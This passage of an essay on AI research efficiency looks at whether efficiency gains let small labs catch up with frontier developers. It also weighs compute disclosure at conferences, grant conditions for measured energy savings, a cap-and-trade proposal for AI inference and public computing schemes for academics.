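Suppose a small lab spends 10²⁰ FLOPs on a training run and a frontier developer spends 10²⁶. Four A100s running at 40% of their maximum speed can supply the small lab's compute in a little over two days. The table applies Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer curve to both budgets, leaving out the 1.9 of loss that no model can remove. It compares two methods. The first doubles efficiency at every budget. The second also doubles it for the small lab, but its gain doubles again with each tenfold increase in compute. The developer's budget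 is six tenfold increases larger, so its gain from the second method is 2 × 2⁶, or 128-fold.

| Method | Small lab's error | Developer's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1.19 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Twofold gain at every budget | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Gain that grows with compute | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

The small lab gets the same benefit from either new method. It also catches up slightly if the gain is constant, because smaller errors are harder to reduce. If the gain grows, the lab falls further behind even though its model has improved. The curve comes from tiny models, so the exact errors are only illustrative.

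If Gundlach and colleagues are right, historical progress looks more like the last row. They estimate that better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs over the period they studied, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from a decade of better hardware.

Small labs have a better chance of catching up where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The leaders can hardly improve on that, so further efficiency gains mainly help people who haven't reached it yet. Methods such as QLoRA also favour small labs, because they remove an obstacle that the leaders never faced.

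Large companies can also benefit more from the same improvement in performance. Tucker and colleagues point out that a method that increases user engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with many users. Pilz and colleagues add that frontier developers increasingly keep their methods secret but can still use whatever academics publish.

Large developers' growing spending makes it even harder for a lab with a fixed budget to catch up. The compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, or doubling about every five months. If the lab found a way to train twice as efficiently and no large developer copied it, the growth in large developers' compute would still cancel the lab's gain in about five months.

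## What could funders and conferences change?

Efficiency claims would be easier to trust if conferences made authors disclose how much computing they used and funders made grant holders measure their savings. Governments could also put a price on computation, or give academics more of it, though a lab with more GPUs might have less reason to work on efficiency.

### Disclosure at conferences

NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that omit its checklist. For the question on computing, authors should give the type of processor, the memory and the running time, estimate the compute for each experiment and in total, and say whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, requests the number of parameters, the hardware and a total computing budget, such as GPU-hours,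 that covers every experiment. Dodge helped to develop the ACL checklist. Together, the NeurIPS and ACL requests come close to the "price tag" that Schwartz and colleagues wanted.

Neither organisation requires the figures; authors can answer "no" and give a reason. Neither asks for an electricity or carbon figure, although under the NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics researchers should consider whether their work will produce a lot of greenhouse gas. In 2021, NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* let language researchers report a model's average running time "or estimated energy cost".

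A reader who knows the type of chip and the total GPU-hours can make a fair estimate of the electricity used, so the missing energy question matters less. Readers most need the total GPU-hours, but authors leave out that figure most often.

CVPR took a different approach in 2026, requiring every author to submit a five-minute form about their hardware but making the questions about compute use optional. Authors who answered those questions compared the compute used for their final model with that used for the best rival method they had tested. They could also report the total for the whole project. CVPR offered efficiency awards to encourage authors to report these figures.

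CVPR's reviewers never saw the forms, and the organisers promised to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. These measures protect authors from prejudice about the size of their budgets, but reviewers can't give credit for efficiency and readers can't compare it across papers. If judges give the awards for improvement over a baseline, authors have a reason to choose a poor one, and researchers have often compared new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW.

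One attendee, mlhonk (2026), reports in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* that the survey's main finding was that papers with more GPUs were more likely to be accepted. The attendee's explanation is that a team with more GPUs can run more experiments and is more likely to find something that works. Better-known labs also have more GPUs, so the correlation doesn't show what causes acceptance. In CVPR's 2027 guidelines, the summary of grounds for rejecting a paper without review includes a missing statement about the use of language models but not a missing compute form.

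Reporting requirements probably increase reporting. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compared language papers from before and after the field introduced a checklist, and found that reporting rose on 8 of 10 items but may then have stagnated. The share of language papers that name their GPUs has also grown, though about half still didn't give both the GPU model and the number of GPUs in 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compares trends before and after four leading AI conferences adopted checklists, but warns that authors may choose conferences by their requirements. Reporting would improve at the stricter conferences if careful authors moved there, even without anyone changing their habits.

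The main objection to checklists is that nobody checks the answers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author who invented the results could answer "yes" to every question. Forgetfulness is probably a bigger problem for compute figures than fraud, since authors in Hao and colleagues' survey had often used more GPUs than their papers stated. Conferences could ask a random sample of authors for their cloud bills or computer logs. CVPR already accepts anonymised logs from volunteers.

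### Measured results as a grant condition

A funder has more power than a conference, because it can set conditions before the work begins and withhold money if the grant holder ignores them. For a two-year grant to develop a new way of compressing language models, a condition might read:

> The grant holder will compare the new method with the strongest published compression method for the same model, and will put equal effort into tuning each. It will run both on the same hardware with the same requests, and report the electricity each uses per thousand correct answers, measured at the server. It will also report the project's total electricity use, including failed experiments. One year and two years after the grant ends, it will list the organisations it can confirm are using the method and estimate how many requests they handle. A small saving, or no adoption, will not breach this condition.

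Measuring electricity per correct answer prevents a team from claiming a saving that comes from worse answers, which could easily happen with prompt compression. Guaranteeing the team its money whether or not the method works removes some of the temptation to cheat. CVPR's optional questions show that researchers can already supply much of this information. The organisers expected the comparison with a baseline to take 10 to 15 minutes, and accepted estimates based on cloud bills or running times.

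Suppose the best existing method uses 300 watt-hours per thousand correct answers and the new one uses 240, a saving of 20%. If the research project used 6,000 kilowatt-hours, the new method has to supply 100 million correct answers before it saves as much electricity as the project used. An applicant could include this break-even number in the proposal, and the funder could compare it with the adoption reports. Neither figure would account for rebound, so the funder still couldn't say how much electricity the grant had saved overall.

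Adoption is the hardest part to count. Download figures include people who tried a tool once, and companies may not disclose which methods they use. The condition therefore covers only users the team can confirm, so it will understate adoption. A funder that wants better figures could pay someone else to survey companies a few years later.

Researchers could reasonably object that early, speculative work can't meet such a condition. A team designing a new kind of chip may have only a simulation, and so no chip whose electricity use it can measure. A mathematician studying why pruning works may have no method to measure. Strict conditions could also push applicants towards safe projects with predictable savings, although a funder such as UKRI wants ideas that may fail.

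This objection is persuasive for chips and theory, but much less so for compression. A lab that has compressed a model can run both versions and measure their energy use within days. Funders could handle the other cases as NeurIPS does, with a separate category for high-risk ideas that have only preliminary results. Applicants in that category would label any energy figure as a forecast, and the funder wouldn't count it as an environmental benefit. In every case, funders should wait until after the grant ends to collect adoption reports, because few methods reach users within two years.

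Someone also has to repeat the measurements. UKRI's call for new technology understandably excludes projects that focus on benchmarking existing tools, but this leaves the checking to others. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026 gave studies that test earlier results their own official track, so academics now have a little more reason to do this work.

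### A price on computation

Disclosure and grant conditions affect researchers, but companies use most of AI's electricity. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose making companies pay for inefficiency through a system modelled on carbon markets. A public authority would give each large AI company a yearly number of allowances, each permitting a set amount of power for inference. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would hold back research. Only companies that use more than a certain number of FLOPs would have to take part.

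The allowances would be free, to discourage companies from moving abroad. Company i would receive

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure in FLOPs, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the energy needed per FLOP, based on what efficient companies achieve. C_i is normally 1, but the authority could raise it for a company that uses clean power or lower it for one that broke the rules.

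Suppose two companies each perform 100 FLOPs and the benchmark is 1 unit of energy per FLOP, so each gets 100 allowances. The efficient company uses 0.8 units per FLOP, so it needs 80 allowances and can sell 20. The other uses 1.25, so it needs 125 and is 25 short. After buying the 20 on offer, it is still 5 short and has to cut its computing by 4%, improve its equipment or pay a heavy penalty. Companies could also save unused allowances for later years.

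Because this formula measures output in FLOPs, it mainly rewards companies for better hardware. A company that finds an algorithm to answer the same questions with half the FLOPs has spare allowances at first, but its measured output then falls by half, and its allowances fall with it. The formula therefore gives little reward for the kind of efficiency Schwartz and colleagues wanted. The authority could count answers instead of FLOPs, but it would have to decide how many short answers equal a long, difficult one.

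The formula doesn't cap total energy use either. If every company doubles its FLOPs, the number of allowances doubles too, unless the authority lowers the benchmark. Wiesner and colleagues wanted a binding cap because it would limit rebound, and this system wouldn't necessarily provide one.

Bornstein and Bedi say that their system provably reduces computation. They assume that a company using x FLOPs suffers a loss of x^(−k) from imperfect performance, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a cost of a for each FLOP. The company does best at

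x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, it can also sell each unused FLOP's worth of allowances at a price b. Using a FLOP now costs it a in electricity and equipment, plus the b it could have earned, so the best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. For example, if k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, computing falls from 1 unit to half a unit.

Bornstein and Bedi have proved, in effect, that companies use less computation when it costs more. The reduction comes entirely from the price, so a tax of b on every FLOP would reduce computing by the same amount. The number of allowances a company gets determines only whether it buys or sells them.

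Their proof also assumes a fixed number of allowances, but their formula ties that number to past computing. If a company exactly at the benchmark used an extra FLOP, it would use up some allowances now and earn back about the same number over the next few years, so it would have almost no reason to compute less. The price b is also fixed in the proof, but in a real market it would fall towards zero if the authority gave out too many allowances.

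Academics would gain very little directly from the system, although Bornstein and Bedi write that it would turn efficiency into money for academics and smaller companies. A university has no large inference business, so it would get no allowances to sell, and a start-up below the FLOP threshold wouldn't either. An academic who invents a more efficient method might get a consultancy or research contract from a company that wants to save allowances, but Bornstein and Bedi themselves complain that large companies simply adopt whatever academics publish. The authority could help academics more by auctioning some of the allowances and spending the proceeds on university computing.

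Governments may resist any such price because they fear slowing growth or falling behind rival countries, an objection that Bornstein and Bedi take seriously. A system in one country could also lead data centres to move elsewhere. In the European Union the environmental gain might be small, because power stations there already need carbon allowances. If AI companies used less electricity, other polluters could buy many of the allowances that power stations no longer needed.

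A simpler option is to tax electricity. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal by Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt, the tax would be one cent per 800 prompts, too little for most users to notice. It would still matter to a company that handles billions of prompts, and unlike the allowance formula, it would reward an electricity-saving algorithm for as long as the company used it. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would treat clean and dirty power alike, which a carbon tax would not.

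### More computing power for academics

Public computing schemes address the shortage of GPUs directly. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and technology companies. A government task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has received far less. In one of its projects, researchers in Wisconsin trained models on spare GPU time at 13 sites, according to CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026). CHTC reports no loss of quality, but doesn't give the size of the models or the number of GPU-hours. Scattered machines are better suited to projects that can be split into many small jobs than to those that need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

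Britain's AI Research Resource is free for researchers to use. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100. That is enough to give 1,362 labs four GPUs each at the same time. Running nothing else, Isambard-AI would take about five years to supply the 246 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre that had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, nearly 37 times as many as Isambard-AI.

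The British government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. That would transform what British academics can do, but it wouldn't bring them closer to the frontier. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 3,000-fold in five years.

By late 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 sites for its AI factories, which are public supercomputing centres for researchers, start-ups and other companies. The EU allocates up to half of the time on the machines it helps to buy, and the host countries allocate the rest. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips similar to Isambard-AI's and could supply the chip-hours Grok 4 used in 14 months. Each planned gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced chips and could supply them in less than four months. But private investors would pay for most of each gigafactory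 and would want paying customers, so academics would probably get only part of the time.

Schemes that give academics more access to GPUs could weaken the pressure towards efficiency, since a lab that no longer runs out of GPU-hours has less reason to save them. When universities installed their first computers, research moved towards subjects that used them. Academics might likewise move towards larger models, which would increase their electricity use.

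But the comparative-advantage argument suggests that many would stay in efficiency research. In the earlier example, a university group could produce either a tenth of an accuracy record or two efficiency results a year, while a company could produce ten of either. Suppose public computing let the university produce one record a year instead of a tenth. It would then give up half a record for each efficiency result, while the company would give up a whole one. The university would have to be able to produce two records a year before its advantage in efficiency disappeared. Researchers don't choose topics by comparative advantage alone, though, and some would surely prefer a chance at a record.

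With access to more compute, labs that keep working on efficiency would do better research, because they could check whether a gain holds in larger models, as Wen and colleagues did with optimisers. A scheme that provides compute could reserve some of it for testing promising methods at several model sizes. Fewer academics might then choose efficiency out of necessity, but companies would have better evidence about which methods to adopt.

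Public computing schemes could also help with disclosure. Their software records how many GPUs each job used and for how long, and many supercomputers also measure electricity use. Operators could publish the totals for each project, including failed experiments, without relying on researchers to remember them.
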